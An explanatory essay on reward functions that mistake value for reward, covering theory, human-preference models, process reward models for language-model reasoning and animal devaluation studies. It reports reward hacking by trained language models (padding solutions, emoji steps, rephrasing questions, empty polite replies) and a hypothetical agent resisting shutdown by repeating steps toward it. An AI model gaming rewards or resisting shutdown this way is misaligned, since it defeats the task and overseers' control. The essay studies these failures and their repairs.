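The paper's main theorem shows that for any degree of conflation, however small, the best policy for the proxy earns a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof requires an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β². When β is 0.1, this bound puts M above 900, but an M of 20 is enough if ε is 0.01.

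In a given world, some small values of β are harmless. When ε is small and M is large, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M. If M is 20, a β below 0.05 never changes the policy, however long the wait, because conflation first has to cancel the penalty of 1 at the instrumental goal. A designer judging whether a reward function is accurate enough therefore also needs to know how rare the real goal is and how large its reward is.

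### Which worlds are at risk?

Marklund and colleagues trace the problem to two properties of the environment:

- Some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

The agent gets stuck at the instrumental goal only because it can stay there and cannot stay at the terminal goal. If it could stay at the terminal goal, it would collect 20 per step and have no reason to stop at the instrumental goal. If it could not stay at the instrumental goal, it would have to go on to the terminal goal. Potential-based shaping also avoids the trap, because it gives no extra reward for waiting in a valuable state.

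The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They also say that their definition is probably too strict for real reward functions. Any modest excess reward at the instrumental goal fits the formula for some β when there are only three states, but with thousands of states, a proxy could over-reward many useful ones without being an exact mixture of reward and value. They still expect anticipated reward to strongly influence the reward functions that systems learn in practice, mainly because of how people make choices.

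### Choosing with an eye to the future

Designers often find it too hard to write down a reward function, so they have a system learn one from people. In a common method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The system then looks for rewards that would explain many such choices. It needs a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the partial-return model:

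P(A over B) = σ(rewards in A − rewards in B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model counts only rewards within the clip, as if the person did not care what happened next.

People do care about the state a clip ends in. In chess, for example, it seems natural to judge a clip partly by its final position, as Marklund and Van Roy (2024) note in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. They propose modeling people's choices between clips with the bootstrapped return, which adds the value of the clip's last state, V(last state), to the rewards within the clip. This value is the reward the person expects after the clip ends, and that expectation may be wrong.

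In the key-and-chest world, one clip shows the agent taking the key, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 10. Another shows it eating the snack, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. The bootstrapped returns are 10 and 4, so a person who chooses by them picks the key with probability σ(6), or 99.8%. With the true rewards, the partial-return model would predict 1.8%. To fit the person's choices, a system using that model must assign taking the key a reward 6 higher than eating the snack. If it correctly assigns the snack 4, it assigns the key 10, which is the key's entire value. An agent that could drop the key and pick it up again started to prefer looping once the bonus for picking it up passed about 2.11.

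Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose people compare two single steps at a time, both starting from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together. If they choose by bootstrapped return and the system fits a partial-return model to unlimited data, the reward it learns equals value plus a constant.

Both clips start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels and the choice depends only on the difference in value between the states where the clips end. Because the partial-return model counts the reward of the state where a clip ends, the same choice under that model must come from a difference in reward between those two states. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference, so the difference in reward must equal the difference in value. Following the links from pair to pair extends this result to every state.

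The constant doesn't affect behaviour, so this is conflation with a β of 1. In the three-state world, this conflation makes the agent stay at the instrumental goal whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). The threshold is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01 and 1.08 when ε is 1/15, so a prize barely larger than the penalty is enough to keep it there.

Real clips are usually longer than one step. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value, and they say that severe misalignment follows, but they do not calculate β for any clip length. The last state's value enters the sum only once, however many rewards the clip contains, so longer clips should produce less conflation. Whether β falls below the threshold then depends on the environment.

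Some evidence suggests that people choose or give feedback in this way. Christiano and colleagues found that their learned reward functions expressed anticipated rewards. Ho and colleagues reported in 2015 that people often give feedback on how good an action is compared with the best one, and that an agent that treats this feedback as immediate reward can end up staying in states that give no reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues found that a model that accounts for future value predicted human choices better than one based on partial return. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories instead of short clips, though this makes it harder to work out which step deserves the credit.

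### Learning the value in order to discard it

The repair that Marklund and Van Roy propose is to fit two functions to the choices at once, a reward r and a value V, with V counting only for the last state of each clip:

P(A over B) = σ(rewards in A + V(end of A) − rewards in B − V(end of B))

After training, the agent keeps r as its goal and can ignore V. r and V can be separated in the data because r counts at each step of a clip, while V counts only where the clip ends. In the chest world, the key's value of 10 would go into V, and the reward for taking the key could stay at 0.

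The theorem assumes that a person's preferences over unlimited futures can be expressed as a reward function, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. It also assumes that the starting point stops mattering in the long run of that imagined future. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions fits the person's choices, and any pair that fits contains a reward function that expresses the person's goals. This holds even if the person's beliefs about the world are wrong.

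To test this, they simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One knew the walls were solid. The other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so gave every corner a high value. The system recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. With short clips that ended in different places, it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger differences in value slowed learning. Showing only pairs of clips that ended in the same square sped it up, because the values then cancel.

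That is a lot of choices for 25 squares, and the simulated people chose by exactly the formula the system assumed. The experiment shows that the method can work when its model of people is right, but it doesn't test the model on real people.

Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens when the model is wrong. They include a third way of scoring clips, cumulative advantage, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one. The table shows whether unlimited data would produce a reward function that matches the person's goals, assuming the agent itself knows how the world works.

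| People choose by | System assumes partial return | System assumes cumulative advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in every row, mainly because it includes partial return as the special case where V is 0 everywhere. If people choose by bootstrapped return but the system assumes partial return, what it learns also depends on which clips it shows. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 and another gives 0.5, but the clips of the first end in a state with value 1 and the clips of the second end in a state with value −1. People pick the first action 82% of the time, so the system wrongly learns that it has the higher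 reward.

The repair assumes that the person's reward depends on states the system can also observe, a limit that more data would not remove. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that people may keep track of a situation in their own way, so the system would have to learn what they attend to as well as what they want. He also recommends that an agent keep learning about its reward while it acts, and ask before doing anything drastic.

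### When the learned reward is an advantage

Replacing reward with value can be disastrous, but replacing it with the optimal advantage does no harm. An action's optimal advantage is its action value minus the value of the state, both under the best policy, so it is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for any worse action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine what happens if people's choices reflect advantages and a system treats what it learns from those choices as reward.

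If the system learns the advantages exactly, using them as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged for any discount factor. The highest reward in every state is then 0, so the best possible return is also 0, and an agent can get it only by choosing a best action every time. The exact advantages are also the rewards that potential-based shaping gives when the potential is the true value, so they make learning fast. Using value as reward omits the subtraction of the current state's value, so the agent gains by being in a good state and loses nothing by wasting time there.

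The trouble starts when the advantages are slightly wrong. Take the chest world without a discount factor, and let each step cost 1. Holding the key is now worth 10 − 1 = 9, and the start is worth 9 − 1 = 8. Suppose the system learns every advantage 1.5 too high:

| Action | Exact advantage | Learned advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0 | 1.5 |
| Eat the snack | −5 | −3.5 |
| Open the chest | 0 | 1.5 |
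| Drop the key | −2 | −0.5 |

An agent that picks the action with the highest learned advantage still takes the key and opens the chest. But an agent that adds up these advantages as rewards gets a total of 3 by opening the chest, or 1 each time it picks up the key and drops it. It can repeat that cycle indefinitely, so it never opens the chest. If the advantages are too low instead, the agent favors finishing in fewer steps. For example, if every advantage were 6 too low, taking the key and opening the chest would total −12, while eating the snack would total −11, so the agent would eat the snack.

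A system can easily make this kind of error because, when both clips in a pair have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both totals equally, so the choices contain no information about the constant. Knox and colleagues suggest letting clips run past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. An episode that ends early then contributes steps with a known reward, which helps determine the constant. In their tests, this brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

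In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences, the two ways of using learned advantages gave different results in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the difference went the way that had been predicted from whether any loop had a positive total. A loop with a positive total hurt the agent where the best policy ended the task and helped it where the best policy went on forever. In the other two runs, both agents were close to optimal.

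So treating an approximate advantage as reward is usually harmless in these worlds, and a Q-learning agent trained on the learned advantages even needed less experience than one trained on the true reward. But the failures are hard to predict, because nobody has worked out what determines whether errors will give some loop a positive total reward. Knox and colleagues warn that a bias for or against ending the task is common even with their remedy.

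They also observe that the usual way of fine-tuning chatbots on human preferences avoids the problem by accident. It treats each response as a complete task and looks for the response with the highest learned score. Since it never adds up the scores over a conversation, it doesn't matter whether they are rewards or advantages. It would matter if a developer used the same scores to train an agent to maximize their total over many turns.

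Advantages have their own weakness because they depend on what people believe. If someone wrongly thinks that a robot can leave a grid on the left and reappear next to the treasure on the right, they will prefer clips in which it heads left. A system that knows the real layout and assumes that the person does too will infer that moving left is rewarding in itself. The model of choice in *SP3O* (2026) falls between the existing ones. It includes a form of action value, so it can reflect what people expect after the clip without all the advantage model's assumptions about what they know.

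### A bicycle, a boat and a ladder

Designers ran into this problem long before anyone defined β. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for getting closer to a goal, and it rode its simulated bicycle in circles. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that was meant to finish laps quickly but was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly.

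In both cases people had written the reward by hand. In a third case, from 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to get past a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video from that work in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs the ladder, and the agent then stays at the top rung instead of going for the key. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate error, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

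The ladder is the best evidence that learned rewards can conflate means with ends in practice. The agent can reach the top rung repeatedly but can finish the level only once, which fits the two properties of the three-state world. However, this is a single well-known failure, found by watching an agent's behavior, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Nobody measured how much value had leaked into the reward, so it also doesn't show how small a leak would have been enough.

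Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases with higher stakes. In one, a company trains an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute at first, then for longer. A reward learned from their sessions might credit each short success. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the reward, so the AI might earn the most by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the company would presumably notice and correct this, but the corrected reward might overvalue some other step.

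The other case is an agent whose user wants it to shut down. Steps towards shutting down are then valuable as means, and a reward that conflates means with ends treats them as valuable in themselves. An agent that shuts down can't collect any more of this reward, so it has a reason to keep taking the steps without ever finishing. It resists shutdown because somebody rewarded it for approaching shutdown, whereas the familiar argument is that staying on is useful for most goals. This problem arises only if the agent can repeat the steps, so a designer could prevent it by making them irreversible.

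### From one kind of error to any kind

Conflation is only one way for a reward function to be wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider errors of every kind in rewards that depend only on outcomes. They ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Their lower bound, in bits, is

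D/p

where p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. D is larger when safe performance is further above what an agent would achieve with an arbitrary goal.

If safe performance is 0.5 on the paper's scale and the figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is not much. The paper argues that the real requirement is prohibitive, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and a proxy would have to cover millions or billions of them. That argument relies on the strong assumption that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but still not between groups. Human preferences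 are far more structured than this, so the bound probably overstates how much a designer has to specify.

The claim that competence causes the harm is better supported, and it holds in the three-state world. With ε at 0.01, an agent that chooses at random spends about 200 steps in the common state, two at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 18 in 203 steps, a true average of about 0.09. An agent that perfectly maximises the faulty proxy earns −1. The 2026 paper proves that, under a mild condition, even a barely informative proxy can improve on uninformed behaviour if something limits how hard the agent optimises it. Developers already limit optimisation when they keep a trained policy close to its starting point or stop training early. Both methods also limit how much the agent can achieve when the reward is right.

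## Does the same error arise when language models are rewarded for each reasoning step?

The same error arises if training adds together the scores for each step. A developer who trains a language model on mathematics problems usually rewards only the final answer, with 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. This outcome reward is hard to exploit, but it comes only at the end of a solution that may run to thousands of words, and it does not show which part went wrong. A process reward model scores each step instead. Many of these scores estimate how likely the solution is to end in a correct answer, so they are values. Adding them up as rewards repeats the mistake that kept the agent at the instrumental goal in the three-state world.

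### What a step's score measures

In this setting, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next step of the solution. The policy is the language model.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each reasoning step as correct or incorrect, producing PRM800K, a large dataset for training process reward models. Human labeling is expensive, so Wang and colleagues automated it in a method called Math-Shepherd. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many of the attempts succeed. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) defines the resulting step reward as the probability of eventually reaching the correct answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no discounting, that probability equals the value of the state.

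The meaning of a step's score depends on how steps are labelled. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a model finish each partial solution eight times and labelled the step correct if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt has a one-in-four chance of success, at least one of the eight will succeed 90% of the time. A score of 0.9 may therefore go to a partial solution that the model usually fails to finish correctly.

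### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose a process reward model gives every step a score of 0.9. One solution takes five steps, and another takes the same five and adds fifteen that restate earlier ones.

| | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 4.5 | 18 |
| Sum of the changes between successive scores | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum score | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Adding up the scores of the reasoning steps rewards padding, because every extra step with a positive score raises the total. Adding up the changes in score from one step to the next avoids this, because the intermediate scores cancel and the total is the last score minus the first, however many steps there are. If the lowest score is 0.9, extra steps leave the minimum unchanged unless one of them scores lower.

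Developers normally add a reward for the correct answer as well, but this may not be enough to prevent the error. Gao and colleagues weighted a correct answer at 5 and each step score at 1. If each step scores 0.9, six extra steps add 5.4, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. A correct five-step solution would then earn 9.5, and an incorrect twenty-step one would earn 18.

Discounting would reduce the advantage of padding without removing it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two sums are 3.7 and 7.9. But nearly all language-model training uses a discount factor of 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

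### Emoji for reward

Gao and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. They tested it on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 |
| Correct answer | 30.6 |
| Correct answer + learned score for the whole solution | 30.6 |
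| Correct answer + summed step scores | 11.2 |
| Correct answer + clipped step scores | 30.3 |
| Correct answer + differenced step scores | 30.7 |
| Correct answer + clipped and differenced step scores | 31.4 |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell further after that. The model's solutions also kept getting longer. In one solution, to a question about a number sequence, the first steps were sensible and scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but later steps were just a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The process reward model correctly gave these later steps low scores, but each one still added to the return, which reached 146.42 for the whole solution.

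This setting has both properties that make conflation risky, since the model can submit a final answer only once but can add steps until it reaches the length limit. That limit caps the damage, whereas in an endless task the damage could keep growing.

Gao and colleagues tested two common remedies on solutions they had padded by hand. Dividing the step scores by the number of steps, or subtracting a penalty for length, could still give a repetitive solution a higher return than the original. Rescaling the scores to a standard range only delayed the failure. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after two training passes to 12.4% after five.

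The paper's remedy, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each score and changes any positive result to 0. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scored 0.9 earns 0 and a step that scored 0.13 earns −0.67. No step can earn a positive reward, so adding unnecessary steps can't increase the total reward. If the threshold is too high, every step earns a negative reward, which gives the model a reason to write too few steps.

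Gao and colleagues also proposed a differencing method called Delta, which gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step earns only the reward for a correct answer. If five steps score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the step rewards are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.8 and 0, which add up to the first score, 0.5. Adding steps in the middle doesn't change this total.

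These repairs mostly prevent harm, since clipping and differencing together beat the plain correct-answer reward by less than one percentage point in the table. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models of two sizes. When the models chose their most probable wording, one did slightly worse with the repaired step scores than with rewards for correct answers alone. When the models sampled their wording at random, all six did better with the repaired scores, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

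### How close is this to shaping?

Differencing resembles potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy by rewarding changes in each state's score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the use of process reward models as a direct application of shaping, with the same guarantee, and rates these models as harder to exploit than outcome rewards. But the guarantee covers differences between scores, and Gao and colleagues' results show what can happen when a developer adds up the scores themselves.

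Even Delta is not quite shaping, because it subtracts in the opposite direction. The table applies both rules to the same five scores. For shaping, the potential is the latest score, except before the first step and after the last, when it is 0.

| Step | Score | Delta reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
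| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | | 0.5 | 0 |

From step 3 onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −0.6, the negative of step 2's score, whatever the model writes at step 3. The Delta rewards from step 3 onwards add up to 0.7, the score of step 3. Training with Delta therefore favours steps with high scores, in addition to steps that lead to correct answers.

Rewarding each reasoning step helps if the step scores are accurate but can mislead the model if they are not. Suppose one opening step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, while another scores 0.3 and leads to one 70% of the time. Gao and colleagues give the step score a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5, so the first opening is worth 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 and the second 0.3 + 3.5 = 3.8, and the model learns the worse one. Exact shaping would have kept the second opening ahead.

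Newer methods use potentials explicitly, but the theorem's conditions still matter. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reasoning-quality score as the potential and claims that the best policy stays the same. In its derivation, the differences in potential add up to the score of the finished response. The theorem requires the final potential to be 0, so this leftover score can change which response is best unless something else keeps it from outweighing correctness. *SHAPE* (2026) varies the discount factor with the length of each segment to discourage wasted words. This adds a preference for shorter reasoning, which may be sensible but which ordinary shaping would not add.

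### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's score should measure progress, the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it. At the time, automatically trained process reward models had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning.

A partial solution may have a high chance of success because of earlier steps, not the latest one. In one of their examples, a search program compares a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 with a step that raises it by 0.20. The harmful step starts from a more promising partial solution, so the chance of success is still higher after it than after the helpful step. A program that ranks steps by that chance therefore keeps the harmful step.

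How much progress a step makes depends on which model will finish the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover, and they found that it should differ from the model in training. If the model's own chance of success defines progress, the reward adds nothing, because a standard actor-critic update already subtracts the value of the previous state. A very strong prover is no better, because it can recover from almost any step, so its chance of success is about the same after useful and useless steps.

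A prover that makes several attempts and keeps the best illustrates why an intermediate option works. Suppose a good step raises the model's own chance of success from 10% to 30%.

| Attempts by the prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In their search experiments, a prover with four attempts generally did best. When they used different models as provers, a weaker model sometimes helped a stronger one more than the stronger model did as its own prover.

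They also used the chance of success under a strong prover as the reward in reinforcement learning. The trained models only rephrased the question and never solved it. A strong prover can still solve a problem after any number of rephrasings, so each one earned a high reward. This is the clearest case of confusing reward with value in language-model training, because the reward was defined as a value.

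Rewarding progress worked much better. Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and accuracy rose by 11% and 15% over the starting models. Both results were more than 7% above training on outcomes alone, and the models matched the accuracy of outcome training in about a sixth of the training steps. These gains are far larger than Gao and colleagues', but the models, scorers and training methods all differed, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the choice of prover.

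This method also departs from shaping, because it credits each step only for its own progress and not for that of later steps. If training added up all later progress, the intermediate chances of success would cancel, leaving a second copy of the outcome reward minus a number that the step could not affect. Crediting only immediate progress gives the model new information but loses shaping's guarantee. A step that helps the prover may not help the model, so Setlur and colleagues require that the steps that are good for one not differ too much from those that are good for the other.

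### The worst step sets the value

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Summation* that developers already avoid sums when they use process reward models to choose among finished solutions, usually ranking each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Given 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, their own process reward model picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt. A process reward model can therefore be good at selecting solutions and still ruin training if the training adds up its scores.

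Their repair makes the value of a step the lowest score among that step and all later ones. Steps after the worst one get nothing. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, their returns are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. To fit this into ordinary training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r by a weight

exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps)

and then add up the results as usual. The constant T was 0.1 in their experiments. In the example, the worst step gets more than 99% of the weight, so the weighted scores add up to about 0.2. With twenty equal scores of 0.9, each step gets a twentieth of the weight and the total is 0.9.

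They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version used step scores alone, another used correct answers alone, and a third used step scores for every problem plus known answers for about 800 of them. Both versions with step scores used the minimum rule. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Step scores | Correct answers | Both |
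|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, with or without the known answers. By training step 80, the model's average accuracy was about 30%, well below where it had started. With the minimum rule, the model trained on step scores also matched the accuracy of correct-answer training in about 30% as many training steps.

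I would trust the comparison between sums and minimums more than the size of the gains. The results come from the best saved version of each model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the combined reward raised average accuracy across five tests by 5 points over rewarding correct answers alone, but 4.5 of those points came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell on AIME24.

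Cheng and colleagues saw three kinds of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task:

- **Thinking without solving.** The scorer gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low ones to steps that carried it out wrongly. Summing made the planning more likely and the attempt less likely, so the model learned to plan and stop.
- **One very long step.** To judge whether a solution was better than usual, one version of the training subtracted an average reward for every step. This penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into one.
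- **No steps at all.** The model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer reads from left to right and cannot tell that no solution will follow, so it gave these responses high scores.

The minimum rule, which scores a response by its lowest-scoring step, still favors a polite phrase that scores 0.95 over a careful solution whose weakest step scores 0.9. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, this kind of hacking appeared at about training step 270 and recurred in every such experiment. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems largely prevented it.

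Checking final answers against known ones did not prevent collapse in every run. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training was stable until step 361. The model then began producing long, repetitive solutions that passed the check because they ended in correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to solutions flagged by a repetition detector helped little, because the model produced other forms of repetition that the detector missed.

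Their scorer was trained on human labels of whether each step was correct, so it did not estimate the chance of success. Its scores were therefore not strictly values, and summing them was not conflation in Marklund and colleagues' sense. But a correct step is still a means to a correct answer, so rewarding every correct step has the same flaw as giving the agent the bonus every time it picks up the key.

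### With a critic or without one

Training on outcomes alone does not solve the credit-assignment problem. PPO handles it with a learned critic that predicts the final reward from each point in the text. Using value this way is safe because the update depends on changes in the prediction, not on the prediction itself.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the training compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

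advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a blunder in the middle of a correct answer. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing.

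In GRPO, the group mean is a Monte Carlo estimate of the starting state's value. GRPO doesn't estimate values for later states, so a partial solution cannot become a secondary reinforcer through a learned prediction. This prevents the conflation, but it also removes information about which steps helped.

Yang and colleagues report that methods without a critic have become the default for language models, although methods with one dominate elsewhere in reinforcement learning. One reason they give is that a language model can restart from the same problem as often as the developer likes, so averaging over many answers can replace the critic's learned predictions. The other is that a critic is usually a full-sized language model, which doubles the memory required. Cheng and colleagues compared four ways of estimating advantages and found similar accuracy for most of training, but the version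 with a critic took about 30% longer to compute its updates.

The choice of training method depends partly on the kind of task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), which surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, describes PPO as the main method for training on human preferences and names InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Claude as examples. For problems with checkable answers, the best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO by rewarding correct answers. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's 2025 report listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Surveys of published work are weaker evidence of how companies train models when they keep that training private.

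Critics still seem to help when reasoning runs very long, provided developers train them carefully. VC-PPO, from Yang and colleagues, addresses two faults in ordinary critics. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which makes its initial predictions wrong. The usual update also shrinks credit as it passes backwards through the text. An update that keeps 95% at each word gives only 0.6% of the credit to a word a hundred places before the end. VC-PPO trains the critic before the policy starts to change and gives the critic its own setting for how far back credit travels.

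Another method, VinePPO, estimates the value of a point partway through a solution by having the model finish the solution from there several times and averaging the results, instead of relying on a critic's estimate. Math-Shepherd also runs trials of this kind, but VinePPO subtracts the average as a baseline, so a solution earns nothing extra for steps that only keep it at a promising point.

### Long tasks with tools

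A language model working as an agent might search the web, edit files and run programs for a hundred turns before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Zhang cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). If each attempt gets only one score, a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same blame as the dozens of sensible actions after it. In one study that Zhang describes, agents trained this way became repetitive. In another, PPO with a single reward per episode failed to learn good policies over many turns, while a method that assigned credit at two levels succeeded.

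Yet most training still rewards only the final result. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) calls GRPO and its variants the dominant algorithms for such agents. One practical reason for rewarding only the result, given in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026), is that labelling every tool action is costly, while a program can often check the final state.

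Automatic step labels are also harder to get when an agent acts on the outside world. A developer can ask a model to finish a proof eight times from the same line, because only the text has to be restored. After an agent has sent an email or changed a database, a fair trial has to restore the outside world too. Zhang shows that if the outcome depends on something missing from the log, it may be impossible to tell from the log even whether an action helped or hurt, because both cases could produce identical logs.

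Some developers therefore reward recognisable milestones. E-GRPO gives research agents partial credit for finding key entities, such as names that the answer depends on. If an agent can collect this credit repeatedly, the same problem arises as with padded solutions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay finishing. Rewarding each milestone only once stops the accumulation, but it can still change which course of action earns the most reward, as the single bonus for the key did when the chest held only 4.

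## Do agents come to pursue learned predictors for their own sake?

Animals and artificial agents often keep working for a learned predictor after it has stopped leading to reward. That alone doesn't show that they want it for its own sake. An agent in the chest world might pick up the key for any of these reasons:

- The key opens the chest, and the agent expects the reward inside.
- The chest is empty, but the agent's estimate of the key's value is out of date.
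- The key has become an end in itself, and the agent would want it even if it knew that no chest would ever open again.

To find out which is true, we have to empty the chests and see whether the agent still collects keys. If it stops as soon as it is told the chests are empty, it only wanted what was in them. If it stops after opening a few empty chests, its estimate of what keys were worth was out of date. If it continues no matter how many empty chests it opens, and finds new ways to get keys when the old way is blocked, then keys have become part of what it is after. This last test only works if the agent is still learning, because an agent that can't learn will also keep collecting keys indefinitely.

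### Spoiling the food

Psychologists usually make the reward unappealing instead of removing it, a method called outcome devaluation. They let an animal eat the food, then make the animal ill with an injection of lithium chloride, so that it comes to dislike the food. They then test the animal without delivering any food, so that it cannot learn during the test that its actions now earn food it dislikes.

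Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals that combined sound and light. Each signal meant that one of the levers would earn sugar pellets. Half of the rats were then made ill with lithium chloride after eating pellets on three days, and the other half received harmless salt water. In a test without pellets, both groups pressed equally often and chose the correct lever equally well. When the pellets came back, the rats that had been ill pressed much less, and their preference for the correct lever was about half as strong as the other group's.

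These rats had either an outdated estimate or a habit that involved no estimate. They cut back once the pellets reappeared, so they were not pressing the lever for its own sake. Training also made a difference. In a second experiment with 23 rats, one signal led to pellets on only half of its appearances during the last three training sessions. Rats that had been ill then pressed less than the others during the unreliable signal, even when no pellets came, but just as much during the reliable one.

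An animal may repeat an old action out of habit, so testing whether it values the predictor itself means seeing whether it will learn a new action to get it. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes such an experiment, published by Parkinson and colleagues in 2005. Rats learned that a cue came before sugar water, and the experimenters then paired the sugar water with illness. When the rats were then given a lever for the first time, they pressed it even though it produced only the cue.

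Rigoli takes this as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself rather than as a means to food. But an ordinary temporal-difference learner would do the same. The cue is absent during the illness, so it keeps its learned value. The first press then raises the estimated value of pressing, just as the key raised the estimate for the side door after the chest was empty. The learner will press again, even though its reward function assigns no reward to the cue. The estimate falls only as the cue keeps appearing with nothing after it.

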